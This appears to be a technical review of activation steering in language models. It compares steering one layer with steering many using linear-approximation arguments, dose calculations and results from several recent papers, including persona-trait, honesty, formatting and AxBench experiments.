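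Projecting the shift onto a direction w in the final hidden state, such as a reading vector, gives a single number. The score along w rises by Σₗ αₗgₗ, where gₗ = w · Jₗvₗ is the gain of layer l. If three layers have gains of 0.5, 1 and 2, a coefficient of 1 at each raises the score by 3.5. A coefficient of 1.75 at the third layer alone also raises it by 3.5.

So to first order, steering several layers can't raise a score on a given input more than steering one layer with a larger coefficient. Any advantage has to come from higher-order effects, from parts of the shift that w doesn't measure, or from differences between inputs or token positions.

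Jₗ depends on the hidden states, so it varies with the input. If it were the same for every input, any set of fixed vectors would have the same effect on the next token as one fixed vector, Σₗ αₗJₗvₗ, added at the last layer. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) measured how much the Jacobian of each individual layer varies. They computed it for 50 inputs to Gemma 2 2B and scored the similarity of the dominant directions from 0 to 1. For unrelated inputs, similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where even related prompts scored only about 0.5. A single vector at the last layer is therefore probably a poor substitute for vectors in the middle layers, where researchers often steer. However, the measure covers only each layer's dominant directions,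 and a steering vector may lie mostly outside them.

Token positions matter because a shift at a middle layer changes the information that attention carries from the current position to later ones, while a shift after the last layer affects only the next token's probabilities. A complete formula would sum over positions as well as layers. Skifstad and colleagues avoid the sum over positions by shifting only the last token's activations.

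### When the approximation fails

The error grows faster than the shift. For a single layer, Skifstad and colleagues bound it by ½C‖δ‖², where δ is the shift and C measures how sharply the layer's response bends, so doubling the shift quadruples the bound. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that also grows with the square of the steering strength. Errors from one layer then pass through all the later ones.

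Thresholds are one source of error in the linear estimate. Suppose a neuron responds only when the trait's component exceeds 1. A shift of 0.6 at either layer 15 or layer 16 alone doesn't activate it, but both shifts together do. The linear estimate misses this because the neuron's derivative is zero below the threshold.

Normalisation is another source of the difference, since each layer rescales the hidden state before using it. Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and is at right angles to a unit vector v. If a researcher adds 10v and the layer rescales the result to length 1, the trait's component and the rest of the state each have length 0.71. Adding 30v instead raises the trait's component only to 0.95 but shrinks the rest by more than half, to 0.32, including whatever the model needs to write a sensible sentence.

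The formula also covers only one forward pass. Once steering changes a single word, the model continues from a different text, and the steered and unsteered runs can diverge completely.

For small shifts, the linear estimate can be very accurate. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, used a simplified linear model with 32 dimensions to predict each layer's gain in GPT-2-large. They then measured the real gains by adding a tenth of a unit vector at one layer at a time. The layers ranked almost identically by predicted and measured gain, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on every dataset they plotted. The average correlation was only 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.81 for the next size up, so they conclude that larger models behave more linearly. However, three sizes of one old model are weak evidence for a general law, and steering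 often uses much larger shifts than the ones they tested.

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested more directly whether effects add across layers. They steered two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3 and Aya, on yes-or-no questions about traits such as conscientiousness, and measured the probability of the answer that matches the trait. When they steered two layers together, the effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by only about a hundredth of a single layer's effect. Steering the three layers with the largest individual effects on each question came within about 2.6 percentage points of the best of all 4,960 possible triples.

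The effect on fluency was much less linear. For one trait on Llama-3, a desire to create allies, Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 30 severe fluency failures when they steered three layers at full strength, 261 with four and 624 with five. Steering that has a near-linear effect on a one-word answer can therefore still produce incoherent text.

### Equal coefficients are not equal doses

Adding vectors at several layers can give a larger total dose than adding one with the same coefficient. Suppose later processing is ignored and every Jₗ is treated as the identity matrix. Three unit vectors that point the same way, each with a coefficient of 1, then shift the hidden state by 3, while a single-layer method with that coefficient shifts it by 1.

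Real vectors from different layers don't point in exactly the same direction. Nelwan and Wicaksono found an average cosine of 0.65 between the vectors of Llama-3's most effective layers. If K unit vectors have a cosine of c with one another and each has coefficient α, the length of their sum is

α √(K + K(K − 1)c)

For K = 3, c = 0.65 and α = 1, the combined shift has length √6.9, or about 2.63. One common correction, which Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested, is to set α to 1/√K. For three layers, this reduces the length to about 1.52, which is still about 50% longer than the single-layer shift. The table gives the length for other cases.

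| Layers | Cosine | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 1/√K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 2.63 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 8.28 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The correction keeps the total constant only when the vectors are at right angles. For three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.65, a total of 1 requires a coefficient of 0.38, not 0.58. Difference-in-means vectors also keep their natural lengths, so the same coefficient produces a larger shift at a layer where the vector is longer.

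Whether steering works can depend on its strength alone. In one of their comparisons, Nelwan and Wicaksono steered Llama-3 at the four layers with the largest average effects. At a coefficient of 1, the probability of the intended answer fell by 4.0 points on average, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose by 143. At half that coefficient, the probability rose by 10.1 points and perplexity rose by only 3.2. One trait accounts for most of the damage to fluency.

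The way researchers measure dose can also favour one side in advance. Nettasinghe and Joseph look for the coefficients that reach a target score with the least "energy", which they define as the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution makes each coefficient proportional to its layer's gain. For gains of 0.5, 1 and 2 and a target of 3.5, it compares with two simpler schedules as follows:

| Schedule | Coefficients | Sum | Energy |
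|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer only | 0, 0, 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.06 |
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Proportional to gain | 0.33, 0.67, 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The proportional schedule has the lowest energy (the sum of the squared coefficients) and steering a single layer has the highest, but the single layer has the lowest plain sum of coefficients. Because energy squares the coefficients, dividing one coefficient equally among 36 layers with the same gain cuts the energy to a thirty-sixth, although the predicted effect is identical. Nettasinghe and Joseph found that steering only the last layer of GPT-2-large often took ten times the energy of their best schedule, but some of that gap must come from how energy is defined.

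Whether energy is a sensible cost depends on how steering does its damage. Suppose that a shift of size a at one layer does damage proportional to a², and that a researcher splits it equally among K layers. The damage becomes

a² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K

where ρ is the degree to which the layers damage the same things. If ρ = 0, splitting among four layers cuts the damage to a quarter, as the energy measure implies. If ρ = 1, splitting achieves nothing. Nobody can read ρ off the coefficients, so the only way to find out is to measure coherence.

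### Counting the same change twice

Adding vectors at several layers can also overshoot because of how researchers compute the vectors. Suppose a trait's component in the hidden state is larger by 1, 2 and 3 at three successive layers when the model shows the trait than when it doesn't. The difference in means at each layer gives these values. The residual stream carries each addition forward to later layers, so adding all three vectors gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 at the third layer, twice the intended 3.

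One remedy is to add only what is new at each layer. This incremental vector is the layer's vector minus the previous layer's, vₗ − vₗ₋₁. In the example, the increments are 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control character traits such as sycophancy. They compute each layer's vector by subtracting the mean hidden state under prompts that suppress the trait from the mean under prompts that encourage it. Each vector therefore includes what earlier layers have contributed, and adding the full vectors at every layer would count those early contributions repeatedly.

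Adding increments solves the problem only if later layers leave earlier changes intact. A component can also grow from 1 to 3 because later layers amplify it, for instance by doubling it and then multiplying it by 1.5. The first addition then produces all the growth, and any further addition overshoots. If later layers shrink earlier changes, adding increments leaves the final component too small. The table gives the final component in each case when the intended value is 3.

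| What later layers do to an earlier change | Full differences | Increments | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy it | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Amplify it (×2, then ×1.5) | 9 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Halve it each time | 4.25 | 1.75 | 3 |

The last column shows a method that works in all three cases. The researcher steers the first layer, reruns the model with that change in place, measures how far the next layer still is from its target, and adds only that gap. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) call this sequential mapping in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. In non-sequential mapping, the researcher computes all the vectors on the unsteered model. The sequential vectors stay fixed once computed, so they close the gap on average but not for each input.

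Nguyen and colleagues tested both versions of Mean-AcT, a method that adds differences in means, on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Switching to the sequential version reduced toxic continuations from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma 2 2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on Llama-3-8B. The same switch made almost no difference on Gemma for a related method, Linear-AcT.

These results support taking earlier changes into account, but probably not because doing so corrects overshoot. If the separately computed vectors had pushed too hard, they would probably have produced less fluent text, but the sequential vectors gave slightly higher perplexity. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a fraction of all the earlier gaps to each sequential vector, with a further term to damp overshoot. Toxicity fell again, to 0.51% and 0.72%, though the spread between runs was large. Perhaps the separately computed vectors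 were too weak at these settings, or pointed in slightly the wrong direction once earlier layers had changed. The concern that earlier changes weaken later vectors is also a reason for recomputing contrast vectors layer by layer.

Skifstad and colleagues calculate the shift at each layer separately for each input while the model runs. They set a target score βₗ* for each layer, read the current score, vₗ · hₗ, and add a shift proportional to the difference, so an input that already shows enough of the trait receives little or no shift. They also use the Jacobians to shape each shift according to what later layers will do to it, whereas fixed vectors can't adapt to either the input or the later layers.

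### What a prompt does at each layer

Prompts also change hidden states, usually without making the text incoherent. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) therefore treats a prompt as steering that the model applies to itself, and distinguishes two ways of measuring the prompt's effect at a layer.

Suppose a model writes a reply after being instructed to be sycophantic. The researcher runs the same reply through the model with and without the instruction. The accumulated effect at layer l, written aₗ, is the difference between the two hidden states at that layer. It includes everything the instruction changed in layers 1 to l.

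To find the local effect, dₗ, the researcher runs layer l twice on the instructed run's hidden states from layer l − 1. The first time, attention can read the instruction as usual. The second time, the researcher replaces the instruction's hidden states with ones from an unsteered run. The input is otherwise identical, so the difference between the two outputs is what layer l itself draws from the instruction.

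In the linear approximation, the two effects are related by

aₗ ≈ (I + Uₗ)aₗ₋₁ + dₗ

The accumulated effect at a layer is the earlier changes, as transformed by that layer, plus the layer's own contribution, dₗ. Subtracting aₗ₋₁ gives the increment, Uₗaₗ₋₁ + dₗ. The increment equals the local effect, dₗ, only when the layer doesn't respond to the earlier changes, which is why increments worked in just one row of the table. Sequential methods measure the remaining gap, which corresponds to dₗ.

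The accumulated effect, aₗ, suits steering at a single layer. If a researcher adds it at layer l in a run without the instruction, the hidden state becomes the one the instruction would have produced, so nothing needs to be added at earlier layers. But the two runs can differ after layer l, because the instruction is still available to later layers only in the instructed run. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore note that single-layer steering can fully reproduce a prompt's effect only if the prompt contributes nothing further after that layer.

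The local effect is the right vector to add when steering at every layer. Adding d₁ at layer 1 gives the instructed state there. Layer 2 then processes that state without access to the instruction, so adding d₂ supplies the instruction's local effect at that layer. Repeating this at every layer reproduces the instructed run exactly, however large the shifts. Adding the accumulated effects at every layer would count the effects from earlier layers more than once. Adding a local effect at only one layer would supply only a fraction of the prompt's effect.

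In practice the match is looser, because a prompt's effect depends on the input and on the token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts shift some tokens strongly, such as those at sentence boundaries, and barely shift others. A conventional steering vector adds the same shift to every token. Heyman and Vandeputte's models keep one direction per layer but estimate a separate coefficient for each token from its hidden state. In the all-layer version, they train the directions and coefficients of all layers together to match the hidden states of the prompted model, so training adjusts each layer's vector to account for the effects of the others.

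Their measurements also help explain why some single layers work better than others. In the Llama models they tested, local effects dip in the early-to-middle layers. In all three models, layers with almost no local effect on most tokens alternate with more active ones. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen and colleagues had chosen for single-layer steering was the last one with a strong local effect or the one directly after it. By that layer the prompt has had most of its effect, so one vector can include nearly all of it.

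### Predictions

A fair test needs to tune the coefficients separately for one layer and for several. It can then compare coherence at the same level of the trait, or the level of the trait at the same coherence. Using the same coefficient per layer for both methods simply gives the multi-layer one a larger dose. With that condition, the arguments so far lead to six predictions:

1. Several layers should help when a trait builds up over depth. A single early vector misses what later layers would contribute, and a single late one leaves few layers to act on it. The advantage should be larger for traits whose local effects are spread over many layers than for traits that one or two layers supply.

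2. They should help when later layers undo an early change. If each layer keeps 90% of a shift, a researcher who wants a component of 1 to remain after 20 more layers has to start with 8.2. Starting with 1 and adding 0.1 at each of the 20 layers holds the component at 1 throughout, for a total of 3. The advantage should therefore increase with the rate at which a single-layer shift fades.

3. They should help when one large shift damages coherence, provided that the layers damage different things (a low ρ). The advantage should be negligible for weak steering and grow with strength.

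4. They should help when researchers fit the vectors jointly, since each vector then supplies only what the others don't. The test is to fit the same layers jointly and separately on the same data, and to give the single-layer vector the same training objective.

5. They should add little when the vectors are near-duplicates. The relevant comparison is between the effects Jₗvₗ, not the vectors themselves, because later layers can turn similar vectors apart or bring different ones together. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that an effective third layer added 8.0 points on Llama-3 despite the similarity of the vectors. That doesn't contradict the prediction, because at a fixed coefficient the third layer also raised the dose.

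6. They should do harm when separately computed vectors overshoot. If overshoot is the cause, lowering the coefficients or adding only the remaining gap should repair the damage. Kunda and colleagues kept their main comparison to one layer because, they write, existing methods degrade a model's output when applied at too many. Their own vectors estimate how each layer responds to trained weight changes with its input held fixed, which makes them close to local effects. Steering all layers with them still did worse than steering one layer on one of three models, so double counting is unlikely to be the only way in which extra layers do harm.

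## Experiments that compare one layer with many

A comparison between steering one layer and steering many is fair only if the two setups match in four other ways. Both should use vectors found by the same method from the same data, because otherwise the effect of a better vector can be mistaken for the effect of extra layers. They should have the same total dose or, better, produce equally coherent text. They should get equal tuning, which for a single layer means searching over layers as well as coefficients. They should also be tested on the same task and scored by the same judge.

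According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), researchers rarely know the right layer in advance, and testing only one fixed layer can make steering along a single direction look unreliable even when it would work well at another.

Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closest to this standard. Heyman and Vandeputte, Kunda and colleagues and Nelwan and Wicaksono ran three of them. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, ran the fourth, with vectors much like those of LAT. Each experiment falls short of the standard somewhere:

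| Experiment | Vectors | Strength | Choice of single layer | Equal coherence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heyman and Vandeputte, personas | Same training target, but fitted jointly for all layers | Tuned | Taken from earlier work | Yes |
| Góral and colleagues | Same | Tuned | Tuned | Unknown |
| Nelwan and Wicaksono | Same | 1 or 1/√K per layer | Largest average effect | No |
| Kunda and colleagues | Same procedure, different trained weights | 1 | Widest gap between examples | Unknown |

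### Persona traits at equal coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte steered either one layer or all layers, and gave either the same shift to every token or a shift that depends on the token. In the token-specific version, the hidden state h at a steered layer becomes

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the layer's steering vector and α is the overall strength. Training also sets w and b for each layer, and these convert each token's hidden state into a strength for that token. In the constant version, the middle factor is always 1.

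Training minimises the squared distance between the steered hidden states and those of a model prompted to show the trait. When a vector is trained for a single layer, the loss covers that layer and every later one. The all-layer loss covers every layer, and one run trains all the vectors together.

The traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte paired five instructions that encourage it with 20 questions and sampled ten responses to each pair. They dropped any of the 1,000 responses that were incoherent or didn't show the trait, then tested on 20 new questions. One judge model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and another rated its coherence, both out of 100.

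They equalised coherence by searching for the α at which each method's average coherence matched a target. The table gives the trait scores when the target was the prompted model's coherence.

| Method | Layers | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | One | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant, trained | One | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Constant, trained | All | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
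| Token-specific, trained | One | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Token-specific, trained | All | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | None | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering all layers instead of one added 35 to 41 points with a constant strength and 22 to 26 with token-specific strengths. It also made token-specific strengths almost unnecessary. They added 9 to 25 points at one layer, but at all layers they lowered the score on one model, raised it by 5 points on another and made no real difference on the third.

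Lowering the coherence target to 80 shrinks the gap. Constant steering's score then rises from 79.3 to 98.9 on the smaller Llama, from 89.0 to 98.9 on the larger one and from 71.6 to 96.1 on Qwen. The gap shrinks partly because no score can exceed 100, but the higher scores also mean that one layer can usually produce the trait if the user accepts less coherent text. The extra layers mainly preserve coherence, which agrees with the prediction that they help when a single large shift does damage.

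Heyman and Vandeputte also measured where that damage might arise. At each layer, they took the distance between the changes made by steering and the changes made by the prompt, and divided it by the size of the prompt's changes. A value of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is no better than not steering. For sycophancy on the smaller Llama, single-layer methods scored above 1 at the steered layer and below 1 at later layers. Steering therefore left the hidden state further from its prompted value than it would have been without steering, and later layers partly corrected this. With token-specific steering at all layers, the match from layer 10 onwards was closer than that between two differently worded prompts for the same trait.

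### What joint training leaves open

The large gains come from vectors trained together in one run, so each layer's vector could supply what the others left out. The all-layer method also had about 30 vectors to adjust instead of one. At the layer where Heyman and Vandeputte compared them, the all-layer vectors were nearly at right angles to the single-layer ones, so all-layer steering was a different solution rather than the single-layer vector repeated at more layers.

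The experiment never trains a vector for each layer separately and then adds them all, which is the condition that would matter most to someone using LAT. It tests difference-in-means vectors at only one layer, in both the main results and the appendices. The results are what one would expect if joint fitting helps, but they can't show how much of the gain depends on it.

Training does not explain the whole gap, because the single-layer vectors were also trained. On the smaller Llama, training raised the score for constant steering at one layer from 28.9 to 57.4, and steering at all layers added another 38.4 points.

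The single layer may also have been a poor choice. It was layer 16 or 20, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had picked for difference-in-means vectors. They had not tested the smaller Llama, for which layer 16 was used. Trained vectors might work better at another layer, but that layer would have to gain at least 35 points to close the gap for constant steering.

### Formatting instructions

In a second task, Heyman and Vandeputte steered models to follow 12 types of formatting instruction, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or answering in JSON. A script checked whether the model complied. They fixed α at 1 for constant and token-specific steering, so they didn't equalise coherence in this comparison. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed, then coherence, for vectors trained to make the prompted response likely.

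| Model | No steering | Constant, one layer | Constant, all layers | Token-specific, one layer | Token-specific, all layers | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 / 92.4 | 11.6 / 91.6 | 61.9 / 90.0 | 62.8 / 89.1 | 69.0 / 85.4 | 72.5 / 84.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 / 94.3 | 10.7 / 94.5 | 36.9 / 90.5 | 54.9 / 89.5 | 68.7 / 90.6 | 66.8 / 88.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 / 90.5 | 19.0 / 89.2 | 69.2 / 81.1 | 62.7 / 87.6 | 61.1 / 84.1 | 61.8 / 81.5 |
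| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 / 96.6 | 13.4 / 96.7 | 50.4 / 94.4 | 66.1 / 95.5 | 71.9 / 82.3 | 85.7 / 94.8 |

Steering with a constant strength barely worked at one layer but worked fairly well when applied at all layers. With token-specific strengths, steering at one layer already worked well. Adding layers then raised compliance on three models and lowered it slightly on Mistral, but reduced coherence on every model except Gemma-2-2B. The worst case was Gemma-2-9B, where compliance rose by 5.8 points and coherence fell by 13.2.

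That drawback seems to come from the training objective rather than the number of layers. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the same all-layer method on Gemma-2-9B to match hidden states instead of response text, it reached 71.3% compliance with a coherence of 95.1. The one-layer version trained that way reached only 47.5% compliance. On the other three models, however, matching hidden states gave lower compliance than matching text. For several instruction types, training barely reduced the mismatch, and Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer can't reproduce what the prompt does in those cases.

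Five of the 12 types also need a detail that a fixed vector can't supply, such as the number of sections to write. When those types are excluded, token-specific steering at all layers beat prompting on three of the four models, and steering at one layer beat it on two.

The ranking changes when steering is combined with the prompt. Token-specific steering at one layer plus the prompt reached 89.8%, 83.2%, 85.5% and 93.1% on the four models, in the order of the table. The same steering at all layers plus the prompt reached 82.8%, 86.4%, 82.0% and 87.6%, so one layer did better on three of the four. This is probably because the prompt already acts at every layer, which leaves less for all-layer steering to add.

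### PCA vectors and a bell-shaped schedule

LAT fits each layer's vector independently, and so did Góral and colleagues. At every layer they took the difference between hidden states for honest and dishonest versions of a prompt, and used the first principal component as the direction. They then spread the steering over depth with a Gaussian schedule:

αₗ = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

The coefficient is largest at layer μ and falls off on either side at a rate set by σ. With σ = 4, the coefficient is 61% of its peak four layers from μ and 14% eight layers away.

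They tested honesty with MASK, a benchmark that asks a model for its belief under neutral conditions, then pressures it to say something false and checks whether the two statements agree. The Gaussian schedule beat both a single steered layer and no steering on six of seven models according to the abstract and results section, but on five according to the conclusion. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised honesty from 20.8% to 38.0%. On Mistral-7B, it raised honesty from 18.9% to 32.9%, but steering a single layer raised it to 40.7%.

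Steering one layer of Qwen towards honesty made it less honest, lowering the rate from 27.0% to 24.4% on the 7B model and from 23.4% to 20.9% on the 14B model. This is odd because Góral and colleagues had tuned both the layer and the coefficient on validation data. A search that included very small coefficients should have avoided most of the drop, so the search was probably coarse or its results didn't carry over from the validation data. The Gaussian schedule reached 33.9% and 30.1% on the same models.

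The vectors may be part of the problem. Góral and colleagues always subtract the dishonest state from the honest one before running PCA, so a PCA routine that centres its input would remove the average effect of honesty. This would weaken the vectors on both sides of the comparison, but the results would still be a poor guide to how correctly fitted LAT vectors behave.

The bigger gap is in the total amount of steering. A Gaussian with a peak of 1 and a width of four layers has coefficients that add up to about 10, whereas the tuned single layer on Llama-3.1-8B had a coefficient of 2. A larger total is fair if the strength of each method was set to whatever worked best. But the experiment measured only honesty, not coherence or general ability, so the schedule could have scored higher by disturbing the model more.

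Góral and colleagues held the total size of the shifts fixed and changed only how it was spread across layers. On both models they tried, the Gaussian schedule beat a uniform spread, a random one and an even band around the best single layer. This is decent evidence that the allocation matters, but the test included no single-layer condition, so it doesn't show whether steering many layers works better than steering one. The Gaussian schedule also beat adapters trained in the style of LoRRA on the same two models.

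### Adding difference-in-means vectors one layer at a time

Nelwan and Wicaksono supply the untrained difference-in-means vectors that the persona experiment lacks, for between one and five layers. They ranked the layers by average effect on the test questions and steered the top ones with a coefficient of 1 each. Averaged over the six traits, the probability of the answer that matches the trait was as follows:

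| Layers steered | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 89.2% |

Steering a second layer helped a little, but adding a third undid the gain on Llama. With a fourth, Llama did worse than with no steering. Averages hide some of this harm, because the same steering can correct one answer and spoil another. In total, across both models and both coefficient schedules, steering the top layer made 12 correct answers wrong, whereas steering the top five made 249 wrong and corrected only 228.

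Steering all 32 layers at full strength made every trait collapse on Llama but left Aya within about a point of its unsteered score. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that each layer's vector moved Aya's answer scores about a tenth as much as Llama's, so the same coefficients may amount to much weaker steering on Aya. They call their explanation provisional.

Overshoot would produce this pattern with separately computed vectors, and smaller coefficients did repair most of the damage at four layers. The choice of layers also matters. With LayerNavigator, an existing rule for ranking layers, the Llama average kept rising, from 81.2% at one layer to 84.9% at two and 86.4% at three.

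Even the gains are hard to attribute to the extra layers, because Nelwan and Wicaksono tested the single layer only at a coefficient of 1. Since they found that effects on these one-word answers are nearly additive across layers, a coefficient of 2 or 3 at one layer might have worked just as well.

Runjin Chen and colleagues, who designed the persona test, compared steering one layer with steering all layers as ways to keep a model from acquiring a trait during fine-tuning. They added the trait's vector while fine-tuning the model on data that encourages the trait, which reduces how much training pushes the weights toward it, and removed the vector afterwards. Steering one layer did not always prevent the trait from developing. Steering all layers with incremental vectors, which avoid double counting, kept the trait near its original level, and the model scored no worse on MMLU, a broad test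 of knowledge, than after ordinary fine-tuning. Strong steering of a finished model while it writes, however, lowered its MMLU score. The all-layer result is encouraging for incremental vectors, but it may not apply to steering a finished model, whose weights can't adapt to the added vectors as they can during training.

### Vectors derived from fine-tuned weights

Kunda and colleagues start from fine-tuning. They train a low-rank adapter that gives the model some behaviour, and multiply the adapter's weight changes by a strength s, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. The steering vector at layer l is the rate at which that layer's hidden state changes as s leaves zero, averaged over many prompts x:

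vₗ = average over x of ∂hₗ(x, s)/∂s at s = 0

Adding vₗ once gives a linear approximation of the whole adapter's effect. Suppose one component of the hidden state rises from 2.0 to 2.1 as s goes from 0 to 0.1, so vₗ has a 1 for that component. If the component would have reached 5 at s = 1, steering takes it only to 3. The full method, HeRD-Merging, also trains corrections for cases where several behaviours are active at once, and is designed to keep the response close to linear.

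The three behaviours were explaining everything through a heavy analogy, replying in bullet points and writing in archaic, overblown language. Kunda and colleagues tested all eight combinations, with 100 outputs for each, and used trained classifiers to detect each behaviour. Adherence is the percentage of outputs that showed a behaviour when they were steered towards it. The last column of the table is the paper's "effective layer count".

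| Model | Best other method, one layer | First-order, one layer | First-order, all layers | Adapters themselves | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.3 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 | 20.3 |

Using more layers clearly helped on Qwen, made little difference on Gemma and worsened results on Mistral. Most of Mistral's decline came from its use of analogies, which dropped from 16.6% to 0.3%. Its use of archaic language fell from 47.5% to 41.2%, and its use of bullet points barely changed.

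The adapters made Mistral produce analogies 76.0% of the time when used directly as weight changes. The behaviour was therefore available at these layers, but converting the adapters into fixed vectors lost it. This suggests that either the response to the weight changes is far from linear, or the right shift differs so much between prompts that an average is useless. On Qwen, the vectors kept most of the adapters' effect.

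The effective layer count describes how evenly the vectors' sizes spread over depth. If pₗ is the squared length of layer l's vector as a share of the total, the count is

P = 1 / Σ pₗ²

Ten layers with equal shares give a count of 10. Three layers with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 2.7.

Qwen gained most from steering many layers, and Mistral did worst. If behaviours that draw on many layers gain most from such steering, Gemma should have gained most and Qwen least, with Mistral in between. The results are only weak evidence against this prediction because they cover just three models. The measure of how much a behaviour draws on many layers also depends on the length of each vector, not its effect on the output, so one long vector in a late layer can dominate the measure while having very little effect on the output.

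The two conditions also differed in more than the number of layers steered. The all-layer runs used adapters trained at all layers, while the single-layer results came from different adapters. Every vector had a coefficient of 1, so the comparison didn't test whether a larger coefficient at the single layer might have compensated. The classifiers also don't measure coherence. Qwen's rise could be due to the larger total dose, so it is less informative than a fall like Mistral's, which double counting probably doesn't explain.

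### AxBench

Gains from extra layers matter in practice only if steering can compete with simpler tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for that comparison. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method that needs training data gets up to 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

To test steering, the model answers everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A judge model then gives 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer includes the concept (c), how well it addresses the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

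score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero, as does an answer that only repeats the word "bridge". Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give a combined score of 1.5.

Wu and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each method detects the concept in a text. The averages below cover two layers in each model, and the representation methods use one layer at a time.

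| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank changes to hidden states) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

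Prompting worked much better than steering, even though Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for every concept, trying 14 strengths on half of the instructions and using the best one on the other half. Prompting had no strength to adjust. The linear classifier detected concepts about as well as any other method but steered worse than almost all of them, much as it had in the 2023 happiness experiment.

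LAT does poorly on both counts, but Wu and colleagues tested it without its templates, which are half of the method. They instead paired hidden states at random from ordinary text. Two random tokens differ in many ways unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge, and PCA will find the largest of those differences. The result shows that random pairing works poorly for arbitrary concepts, but it is weaker evidence about an honesty vector built from matched prompts.

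Some of the other low scores also reflect how the benchmark applied a method. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders come close to AxBench's LoRA score when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. They would still score below prompting, which beat LoRA at every layer tested.

### All-layer steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The original AxBench results for steering vectors come from single layers. Heyman and Vandeputte ran their methods on the benchmark's two subsets for layer 20 and compared steering one layer with steering all layers. They again trained the vectors to match prompted hidden states, but the example responses came from a stronger model instead of the model they steered.

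| Method | Layers | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | One | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant, trained | One | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Constant, trained | All | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-specific, trained | One | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Token-specific, trained | All | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | None | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT, improved training | Several | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | One | 0.742 | 1.091 |

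HyperSteer trains a second network to produce the intervention from a written instruction. Token-specific steering at all layers did better than HyperSteer, prompting and every fine-tuning method in the comparison. How much of the gain comes from the extra layers depends on the training objective. On the 2B model, training a single layer on response text raised its score to 0.618, so the fairest comparison there is between 0.618 and 0.871, a gap about half the size of the one in the table.

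All-layer steering's lead over prompting also comes from a higher score for including the concept, which outweighs a lower score for addressing the instruction. On the 2B model, steering scored 1.064 for including the concept, against 0.719 for prompting, and 1.427 for addressing the instruction, against 1.760. The differences on the 9B model were smaller but in the same directions. Someone who mainly wants useful answers that include a little of the concept might still prefer prompting.

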